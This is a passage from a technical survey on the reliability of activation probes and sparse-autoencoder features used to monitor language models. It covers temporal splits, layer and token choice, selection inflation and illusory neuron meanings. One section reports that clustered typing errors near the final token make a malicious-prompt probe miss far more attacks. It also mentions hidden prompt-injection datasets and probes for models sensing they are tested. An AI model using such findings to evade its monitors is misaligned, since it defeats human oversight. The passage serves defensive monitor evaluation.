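Even if both classes cover the same dates, a probe may lose accuracy as language and events change. A forward split tests for this by using only training texts that are older than every test text. With data from January 2024 to December 2025, an experimenter might train on texts through March 2025, leave out April to June, and test on July to December.

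The three-month gap prevents the same events from appearing in both the training and test sets. News stories run for weeks, and a new jailbreak may circulate in many versions within days, so without a gap the first test texts may closely resemble the last training texts. A gap can also simulate the real delay between collecting labels and deploying a monitor. The right length depends on the material, and the experimenter can try several to see whether the score still changes.

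As with held-out datasets, the experimenter needs an inner split to choose the layer, regularisation strength and threshold. The validation texts in this split should also be later than the training texts. In this example, the experimenter could train on texts up to September 2024, leave out October to December, and choose the settings on texts from January to March 2025.

A gap doesn't remove texts that people copy or quote months later. To find these near-duplicates, the experimenter can adapt the filter that Shi and colleagues used to keep training text out of their non-members. It splits each text into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens and computes

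η = sequences that also occur in the training data / all sequences in the text

They kept a text only if η was below 20%. This filter works for articles but not for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", which are too short to contain such a sequence. Filtering short texts requires shorter sequences or a direct comparison of their words.

When one of two near-duplicates falls in the training period and the other in the test period, it is usually better to remove the training copy, so that the test set still resembles the later period. If users resend old prompts, the experimenter should also report a score with all the copies left in, which estimates performance on actual traffic. The filtered score estimates performance on new material.

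A truth probe may also fail on statements about events after the language model's training cutoff because the model has no information about them, even if the probe's direction still works. The experimenter should therefore keep the probe's training and test periods on the same side of the cutoff, or report results for later events separately.

A lower score in the later period may also mean that its texts are harder. To check, the experimenter can train a second probe on some of the later texts, using the same number of examples, and test both probes on the rest. Suppose the old probe scores 90% in its own period and 82% on the later texts, and the new probe scores 84% on those same later texts. Then only 2 points of the old probe's 8-point drop are due to the age of its training data.

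### Withholding whole regions and periods

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used block hold-outs for a different purpose. They trained ridge regression probes on Llama-2 activations to predict where a named place is, or when a person died, a work appeared or a newspaper published a headline. On a random split, the probes recovered much of this. But the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe might learn each country's latitude and longitude from the training labels, in which case it would put every French town at the centre of France.

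To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one whole country from training, measured the error there, and repeated this for the others. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods. Their error measure is the share of all items whose predicted position is closer to the true point than the prediction for the item itself. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the averages were:

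| Data | Withheld block | Error, block in training | Error, block withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

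Withholding a country more than doubled the error, but the error stayed well below chance. The probes tended to put a withheld country in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location and the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They add that the model might instead use a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders, which this test would not rule out.

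Withholding a period had much less effect, but this doesn't show that the probes would work on future texts. A withheld decade usually has training data from the decades before and after it, so the probe only has to interpolate between them. Only the first and last periods lack data on one side, and the average combines their results with those from many other periods.

Withholding a whole type of item raised the error more than withholding a decade did. In the data on songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271 when the researchers withheld one type, such as all the books. They note that the predicted order was still largely right, so the error was mainly in the overall level of the dates.

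There is little direct evidence on how quickly activation probes lose accuracy over time. Gurnee and Tegmark tested probes on gaps within the time range covered by the training data, and the membership studies compared old texts with new ones instead of testing a fixed probe on later periods. Verma's date split hardly lowered the scores of fake-news classifiers, but those classifiers used text rather than activations, and the two groups of publishers differed in style throughout the collection. Training on earlier data and testing on later data can't expose a surface cue that stays the same over time.

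Das and colleagues found vocabulary changes within a month, which makes some drift in probes plausible but doesn't show how much accuracy a probe would lose. Without a published rate of decline to plan around, the operator of a monitor has to label a sample of recent texts at regular intervals to check whether the probe still works.

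## How the choice of layer and token position changes the result

A probe usually reads only one of the many activations a model computes for a text, and these activations differ in how strongly they encode the concept and its surface cues. The choice of layer and token can therefore change what the probe detects as well as how accurate it is.

### What changes with depth and position

In the earliest layers, an activation depends mostly on its own token, so a probe can easily recognise individual words. Later layers mix in more of the context, which is probably why it was harder for a probe to memorise words from ELMo's second layer than from its first. The final layers are used to predict the next token, and this may make other information harder to read.

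In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 24 text classification tasks on token-averaged activations from nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Moving from the final layer to 60% of the model's depth changed mean accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. At that same depth, probes trained on the rescaled vector that enters the layer's feed-forward step beat final-layer probes by 2.0 to 3.5 points in every model, so the point within a layer mattered more than the depth. Rescaling also changes how a penalty on the probe's weights acts, which may explain part of the gain.

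The activation at the last token can carry information from all the earlier tokens, but it also reflects which word or punctuation mark the last token is. Averaging activations over tokens makes a probe less dependent on any one token, but it also weakens the signal from a concept that affects only a few.

Suppose a text has n tokens and the concept shifts the activations of k of them by a, measured along the probe's direction. Each token also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A probe that reads one of the k tokens has a signal-to-noise ratio of a/σ. For a probe that reads the average, the ratio is

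(ak/n) / (σ/√n) = (a/σ) · k/√n

Averaging over n tokens is better than using a single token only if the concept affects more than √n of them, which means more than 20 in a text of 400 tokens. A formal tone may affect that many, but a single harmful word probably does not. Real noise is correlated between tokens, so averaging helps less than this formula implies.

The exact token position sometimes hardly matters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes for a model's preferences between tasks at three tokens around the end of the user's turn. In the middle to late layers, all three positions gave essentially the same direction. Probes trained on activations averaged over the words of the task did clearly worse in Gemma-3-27B, the only model where this was tested.

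### Typing errors near the token being read

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), who work for the security vendor Zenity, measured how ordinary typing errors affect activations and the probes applied to them. They replaced letters in 100 prompts with their neighbours on the keyboard and compared activations before and after in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

At the edited token, the activation rotated by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with no consistent trend across the four layers tested in each model. A large change is expected there because the edit replaces the token. The effect then faded quickly, falling below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens at all four layers in Llama. The other two models showed a similar decline.

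An error matters most when it is close to the token the probe reads. At the end of the user's turn, a typing error ten tokens earlier rotated the activation by 4.7 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop rotated it by 7.9 degrees, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 26.4 degrees. For comparison, the activations of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6 degrees at the same position.

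David and colleagues then trained a linear probe for malicious prompts on 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. The probe read layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's turn. They tested it on new texts from the same datasets, with and without a cluster of errors near the end. The errors averaged 3.3 character edits per text and included misspelled words, a misplaced capital and changed final punctuation.

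| Last-token probe | Original texts | With clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Detected at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detected at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |

AUC hardly changed because the errors barely affected most scores. The median score of the malicious prompts stayed the same, but for one in twenty the predicted probability fell by at least 0.49. These few prompts have little effect on AUC, which averages over all pairs of malicious and benign prompts, but they make up much of what a monitor with a strict threshold misses. An outdated threshold does not explain these misses, since the researchers had reset it to give 1% false positives on the altered texts.

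A small neural network at the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so a more powerful classifier did not help, but reading more tokens did. The researchers compared five readouts under clustered errors and scattered ones, with a misspelling in every second word. They also held out each of the 29 datasets in turn, without adding errors. The error columns below show the change in detection at 1% false positives, in percentage points.

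| Readout | Clustered errors | Scattered errors | Held-out AUC | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | −12.0 | −6.9 | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Whole message, equal weights | −0.3 | −16.8 | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Whole message, learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 | 0.918 | 81.0% |
| Whole message, highest values | −0.5 | −3.9 | 0.879 | 82.1% |

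A few bad tokens at the end of a message barely change an average over the whole message, but averaging does worst when errors affect half the words. Using learned weights or taking the maximum can give damaged tokens less influence. The three whole-message probes also pass each token through a small neural network, so position is not the only difference between them and the first two probes.

Some of the loss under scattered errors may reflect real changes in how the model processed the text. A language model judged that 94.6% of the altered prompts it checked kept their intent, but only 50% to 76% of the replies to prompts with scattered errors were equivalent to the original replies, depending on the model and type of prompt.

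Performance fell much more on new datasets than on text with typing errors. The last-token probe had an AUC of 0.998 on familiar datasets, while the five readouts had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on held-out ones. The held-out AUCs are averages over only seven datasets, because the other 22 each contain only one class. Across those seven, the last-token probe's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.164, which gives a standard error of 0.06. The ranking of the readouts also depends on the measure, since learned weights had the highest AUC and maximum values had the highest accuracy.

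Changing the readout sometimes reversed how most of a dataset was classified. The last-token probe caught every attack in InjecAgent, where instructions are hidden in tool results, but also flagged 93% of the harmless function calls in the xLAM dataset. The probe that takes maximum values caught only 6.6% of the InjecAgent attacks and flagged 0.1% of xLAM. Both datasets involve tools, so each probe's output may have depended more on the unfamiliar format than on the intent.

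David and colleagues also tried probing a position away from the errors. They appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retrained the probe at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model replied. Detection was then 99.3% on the original texts and 98.7% with clustered errors. Training the ordinary last-token probe on texts with errors was less effective, at 93.8%. On the seven held-out datasets with both classes, the appended text raised detection from 38.9% to 47.2%, so most malicious prompts from a new source still went undetected. The probe tests used one layer of one model, and the appended-text method needs an independent check.

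### Averages compared with the last token

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 ways of combining a passage's activations into one vector. It tests them on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, toxicity and hedging, and on three models. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long.

| Mean AUC over 17 concepts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (the best method) | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.776 |
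| Average of all tokens | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| Last token | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| First token | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.507 |

Probing the last token works better than probing the average over tokens in Llama, but worse in the other two models. Overall, the best method leads the last token by only 0.016, but Agarwal reports a lead of 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty. The first token is useless for probing because it is the same marker in every text and contains no information from the tokens after it.

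The overall averages hide two problems with the data. Nearly every method has an AUC above 0.90 on six concepts, and for four of these the positive and negative passages come from different sources. For academic tone, for example, the positive passages are paper abstracts and the negative ones are Reddit posts. A probe can separate them by topic or layout, which almost any way of combining tokens preserves.

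AUC was only 0.39 to 0.41 for causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality. Agarwal calls this near chance and concludes that the activations lack the information, but a score that far below 0.5 suggests a systematic error. For these concepts, the negative passages are copies of the positive ones with the words that signal the concept removed. If cross-validation put a passage in the training set and its copy in the test set, the probe would have learned the opposite label for nearly the same text. Keeping each pair on one side of the split would show whether this explains the low scores.

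Agarwal also reports that the results were stable across layers, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. These correlations are calculated across all combinations of concept and method. Since some concepts are far easier than others in every layer, the correlations would be high even if the order of the methods changed from layer to layer.

### Reading truth at the answer

In a long reply, the words that make the answer right or wrong may come well before the end. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and compared probes at different tokens throughout the reply. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table gives AUC for Mistral-7b-instruct, with the layer for each position chosen using validation data.

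| Token | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Winobias (pronouns) | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The exact answer was also the best position for Llama-3-8b-instruct, although on TriviaQA it beat the end of the reply by only 0.02. The scores at the end of the question are a reason for caution, because the model has not written an answer yet. A probe there may detect that the question is easy, which predicts a correct answer but isn't a property of the answer.

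*Inside-Out*, a 2025 follow-up, reduces this concern by comparing answers to the same question, so the probe cannot use the question's difficulty to rank them. Its linear probe ranked candidate answers better than any method based on the model's outputs, with an average relative advantage of 40% across three models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

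The exact answer is harder to use in practice. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that finding it requires the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't have. Orgad and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model to extract the exact answer, so any extraction mistakes would also affect the probe.

Choosing a better layer and token position did not make the probes generalize well to other datasets. For each test dataset, Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on it, then tested probes trained at that position on other datasets. The probes rarely did better than a simple score based on the probabilities of the output tokens, except between tasks that need similar skills. This was despite two choices that favored the probes: selecting the position using the test dataset and counting a reversed ranking as a success. *Are the Hidden States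 Hiding Something?* likewise found that probing results carry over poorly to text that a model generates itself.

### Evaluation signals and model size

The best layer can differ greatly between models of the same family. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) looked for a signal that separates test prompts from prompts in real use. At each layer of 11 models, Manek computed the probe's direction as the difference between two average activations, using 203 pairs of synthetic prompts that ended in an answer such as "A" or "B". Manek then scored 400 prompts from another dataset by averaging over their tokens, and reported the layer with the highest AUC as a depth from 0 (the start of the model) to 1 (the end).

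| Model | Depth of best layer | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 |

The best layer tends to be late in small models and early in large ones, except in the smallest Qwen model. In the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, it was near the middle. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers, but recommends caution about this interpretation.

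A surface cue is at least as likely an explanation for the results on the largest Qwen models. Manek counts layers from one and takes each activation before the layer's attention step. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer, where no token has yet received any information from another. If the paper describes its indexing correctly, the probe's direction there depends only on the answer tokens, and a prompt's score is a weighted word count. An AUC of 0.754 would then mean that the two groups of prompts use different words. A word-count classifier trained on the same prompts could test how well wording alone separates the groups. Manek checked for memorised test questions, but that does not test for differences in wording.

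The best layer for Gemma 27B is also uncertain because of sampling noise. With 200 prompts in each class, the AUC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of 0.029. If the probes at all 46 layers were uninformative and their scores were independent, the best would score 0.56 on average, not far below the reported 0.586. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so picking the best layer inflates the score by less than this, but the noise still makes a weak peak hard to locate.

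### How picking the best combination inflates a score

The same thing happens whenever an experimenter tries many layers and positions and reports the best test score. Suppose there are 32 layers and five positions, 160 combinations in all, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 test texts, the measured accuracy of each has a standard deviation of

s = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 points

If the scores of any two combinations have a correlation of ρ, the best score is on average about

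80 + 2.67 · s · √(1 − ρ)

The factor 2.67 is the expected maximum of 160 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the scores were independent, the best combination of layer and token position would appear to have an accuracy of 87.5%. In practice, probes at neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation ρ of 0.8, the best score is 83.4%, which is still 3.4 points too high.

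Ten times as many test texts would reduce this error to 1.1 points, but a larger random test set still wouldn't show which layer works best on new sources. Suppose one layer scores 99% on a random split and 70% on new sources, while another scores 97% and 85%. Choosing by the random-split score would select the first layer, and a larger random test set would only make that choice more certain.

Choosing the layer by its score on held-out datasets would avoid this mistake, but the selected layer's score would again be too high. The nested leave-one-dataset-out procedure described earlier prevents this because it chooses the layer and position without using the dataset that provides each test score.

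The procedure may choose layer 14 when one dataset is set aside and layer 20 when another is. The average test score therefore estimates how well the whole method works, including the choice of layer, rather than the accuracy of any single layer. If the chosen layers vary widely but the scores do not, the choice probably matters little. For the final monitor, the experimenter repeats the selection using all the datasets.

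Researchers sometimes choose a layer using the same data they test on, though some acknowledge this. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports the best layer's AUC on its held-out data and explains that this does not measure how well a method for choosing the layer would perform. It recommends choosing the layer on a small, separate labelled set, since the best depth differed between models. Odonnat and colleagues call their best combination an "oracle" because finding it requires the test scores. Their fixed choice at 60% depth recovers 86% of the oracle's gain without a search, but they picked 60% after seeing the same results, so it needs testing on other models and tasks.

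The order in which researchers choose the layer and the readout can also favour one readout. Ying and colleagues first picked five layers using activations averaged over tokens, then compared averaging with other readouts on those layers. Averaging performed best, but the last token might have done better in layers that the first step excluded.

### Whether a later layer removes a cue

A cue present in an early layer remains in later ones unless one of them cancels it, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. Probing a later layer therefore may not solve the problem, even though later activations depend less on individual words. When concept and cue coincide in training, the mass-mean probe discussed earlier follows whichever moves the activation further. Suppose the cue moves it by 6 at every layer, while the concept moves it by 2 in an early layer, 5 in a middle one and 7 in a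 late one. The probe then follows the concept only in the late layer, and an experimenter who tested only the first two would see the same failure in both.

In real models, probes sometimes work better at later layers and sometimes at earlier ones. The truth probes that reversed their answers on negated statements did so in early layers but not in middle ones. In Fomin's data, detection of the hidden instructions in BIPIA rose from 7% at layer 19 to 63% at layer 31. But when Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption grew more severe.

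Changing the layer made almost no difference to how many of HarmBench's harmful requests Fomin's probe caught. It caught between 43% and 46% of them at all five layers tested, from 19 to 31. Reading the final token of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message raised this to 65% at layer 31, but lowered detection of the attacks hidden in LLMail's emails from 71% to 29%. None of the seven combinations of layer and position tested did well on both datasets.

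## Single neurons and sparse features that look selective

A trained probe combines thousands of numbers, so you can't tell from its weights what it detects. Some researchers instead look for a single unit that seems to respond to one concept, either a neuron (one of the numbers in a model's internal vectors) or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But they still choose the texts on which they observe the unit, and that choice can make it look far more selective than it is.

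### Precision and the base rate

A unit fires on a text when its value exceeds a threshold. Its precision is the share of the texts it fires on that contain the concept. Its recall is the share of the texts containing the concept that it fires on. If a share π of the corpus contains the concept, the unit has recall r and it fires on a share f of the other texts, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

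Suppose a unit fires on 90% of texts with the concept and 2% of the others:

| Share of corpus with the concept | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 97.8% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 90% | 83.3% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 90% | 31.3% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4.3% | 0.08 |

The unit behaves the same way in every row. On a balanced dataset it looks like a detector of the concept, but in a corpus where the concept is rare, most of the texts it fires on are about something else. To reach 90% precision when 1% of texts have the concept, it could fire on only 0.1% of the others.

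*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes some SAE features with an activation density above 90%. If a feature fires on 90% of tokens, its precision for a concept present in 1% of them can't exceed about 1.1%. The paper's "coffee" feature also fires on the start-of-text marker about as strongly as on text about coffee. Scoring a text by the feature's highest value therefore requires excluding that marker.

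### Finding neurons with sparse probes

To locate individual neurons, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. The study covered seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or the occupation of a person it names.

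One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95. But in the raw counts, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The neuron apparently responds to headings in general. Section titles are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score.

The choice of negative examples determines which explanations a test can rule out. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a dataset of politicians' names and other people's names can't distinguish a neuron that responds to politicians from one that responds to political content. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name could look selective for politicians.

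Precision and recall can also suggest how the concept a neuron responds to differs from the experimenter's. One neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs because it fired on every passive verb and also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs because it fired on most verbs but not passive ones. Low precision may also mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

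The researchers found many neurons that distinguished a phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly from phrases that share only one of its words. The same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider range of text. Adding up the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the unrelated phrases that triggered each neuron were mostly different. So a neuron with poor precision on its own can still be useful in a small group.

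Neurons that respond to the language or type of a whole document were better candidates for single-concept neurons. One neuron fired on the word "return" only in Go code. Another responded to French, and fixing it at zero increased the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8% while hardly affecting other text, which is evidence that the model uses the neuron. In the largest model, disabling one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

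Even the French neuron fired on some French names in text written in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because a random sample will probably miss the rarest inputs that activate it.

### The strongest examples

Researchers often interpret a unit by reading the texts on which its value is highest, but these can be unrepresentative of the other texts on which it fires. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 texts about chess, with an average value of 6, and on 20,000 texts about other games, with an average value of 3. Both sets of values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The 20 strongest examples will almost certainly all be about chess, although chess accounts for less than 5% of the texts on which the unit fires. Reading examples from the whole range of values would show that the unit also fires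 on other games.

The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They recorded the final-layer activation at a special token that represents the whole sentence, then ranked the sentences by the value of one neuron at a time.

In a collection of questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or case. Each list suggests a clear interpretation, but the three have little in common.

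To see how often this happens, the researchers had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were top examples and which were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
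| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore resemble one another. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others, and they reported between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction.

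They support the second explanation with a score for how closely the distances among a neuron's top sentences match the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is unclear how much of the illusion the second explanation accounts for.

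Some directions did have a consistent relation to the text. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of all neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's value rose. For 1.6% of pairs, the trend was the same in all four collections. That share is far higher than chance would produce, but most trends found in one collection did not hold in all four.

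### SAE features as inputs to a probe

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to solve the problem of neurons that respond to several things. If each SAE feature represents one concept, a probe trained on features should need fewer labels and rely less on surface cues than one trained on raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly using layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and four other types of classifier on the raw activations.

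The researchers chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, so that test scores didn't influence the choice. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than when SAE probes were excluded. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when they reduced the training set to as few as two examples or made one class rare.

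Validation data are unreliable when their labels are wrong or the test texts differ from them. For those settings, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. Logistic regression did better on average when they flipped up to half of the training labels. It also generalised better to eight altered test sets, which included translated sentences and cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

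One SAE feature detected English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, and its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", matched the task. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The feature was inactive on the French phrase for "living room", so it responded to the English wording rather than to the kind of room.

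The researchers also asked a language model to rank features by how relevant their descriptions were. Removing the least relevant features from the probe raised AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets but failed on a third. In the living-room task, the lowest-ranked feature was described as representing laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences (0.648), so the description was a poor guide to which feature would generalise.

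Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it. When they took each feature's highest value over the text, SAE probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% once the raw-activation probes could also learn which tokens to read. The researchers don't rule out that better SAEs or better-tuned SAE probes would do well.

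### Cues that a feature makes visible

Single features can still help to find problems in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the best single feature for each task, together with a description that a language model had written from examples:

| Task | Automatic description of the feature | AUC | What the feature appears to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text by a person or by ChatGPT | Statistical or numerical data | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |
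| Topic of a news story | Mathematical or programming notation | 0.99 | Length of the text |
| Place in Italy | Names of researchers and authors | 0.99 | Italian subjects |
| Headline from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.78 | Unclear, possibly a surface cue |

The feature for ChatGPT's texts led the researchers to check how the texts ended, and they found that ChatGPT's ended more often in a full stop and people's more often in a space. They could have found this without an SAE, since a logistic regression probe also scored punctuation highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The practical advantage of SAEs is that public databases already provide examples and descriptions for many features, and a probe built from features can reveal several cues separately.

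The descriptions were often wrong. The one for Italy would have led a researcher to reject a feature that suits its task, and the one for ChatGPT's texts omits punctuation. Researchers have to check a description against the texts on which the feature fires, including those where it fires weakly.

A feature also helped to find wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. It fired on several ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical", such as "He will can go". Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. Overall, the two methods agreed with the vote about equally often, so the feature must have agreed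 with it less often on the undisputed sentences.

Stricter labelling rules can exclude some surface cues. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a language model reads ten examples that strongly activate a feature. It counts the feature as a concept only if a common meaning fits at least six of them and no rule about wording or layout is enough to explain the activations. This test would reject a feature that responds to a fixed phrase, but strongly activating examples alone can't show how the feature behaves on other text.

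*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that a search through thousands of features will find many apparent correlations by chance. For example, if a researcher compares 16,384 independent features on 100 positive and 100 negative texts, and none of the features is related to the label, the best one will still have an AUC of about 0.66. Testing the chosen feature on fresh texts removes this error.

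### Inserting a feature's favourite words

If a feature really represents a concept, a few associated words should not make it fire on unrelated text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose values differed most between step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text. They measured the difference by

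d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

They then found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted three of them into web text, at the start, at regular intervals or in place of random words. They also tried short phrases, and words with the context that usually precedes them. For each feature, they kept the largest increase over the unaltered web text, again measured by d.

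Across 22 combinations, the insertions raised the values of 45% to 90% of the selected features, counting effects as small as d = 0.2. In the 14 combinations from the three main models, an average of 44% of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). These results are somewhat inflated because they use the largest of several increases. Because d compares a feature's values only with those on ordinary text, a large d doesn't mean that the feature became as active as it is on reasoning text.

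The researchers examined 248 features that had passed the insertion test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might detect, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

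This second test is very strict, and deliberate counterexamples don't show how often a feature fails on ordinary text. The French neuron might also fail the test, since it fires on French names in other languages. Running the test on features whose meaning is well established would show whether any can pass. The result is also better evidence about how researchers select features than about SAEs in general, because mathematical solutions and web text differ in source and style as well as in reasoning.

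Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why SAEs may favour cues. They model an activation h as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus reasoning that varies from text to text across many directions. An SAE with ideal directions W represents h by the values z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term penalises the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by λ. If the directions are perpendicular, the solution moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets to zero any coordinate whose absolute value is below λ/2.

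Suppose the cue has length 1 along one direction, while the reasoning part has the same squared length on average but is spread randomly over 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. With λ = 0.4, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. About 95 of the 100 reasoning coordinates become zero, and the reasoning part keeps only 1.2%. The cue then stands out as a single strong feature, even though the two parts started at the same average squared length. This is a simplified model of how an SAE represents an activation, and it doesn't cover how training produces the SAE's features. Reasoning may still be present in a combination of many features.

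### Features that miss part of the concept

A feature with high precision can still miss most examples of its concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generated new texts similar to those that activate a feature and checked whether the feature fired on them. Human judges could not distinguish the new texts from the originals, but many interpretable features often failed to fire. Average sensitivity, a form of recall, was lower in SAEs with more features. A larger SAE may therefore have more specific features that miss more examples of their concepts.

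Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar division in artificial sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features tracked only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over several features. Probes generally stopped improving after about ten features. Changing the value of the feature most closely linked to one concept often affected other concepts too, so even a feature that tracks a single concept may not control it selectively.

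A monitor's operator can combine several features to catch cases that one feature misses. But choosing and weighting the features requires labelled examples, and if a surface cue predicts the labels, the combined probe can learn that cue, just as a probe on raw activations can.

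## Building training data in which the surface cue does not predict the label

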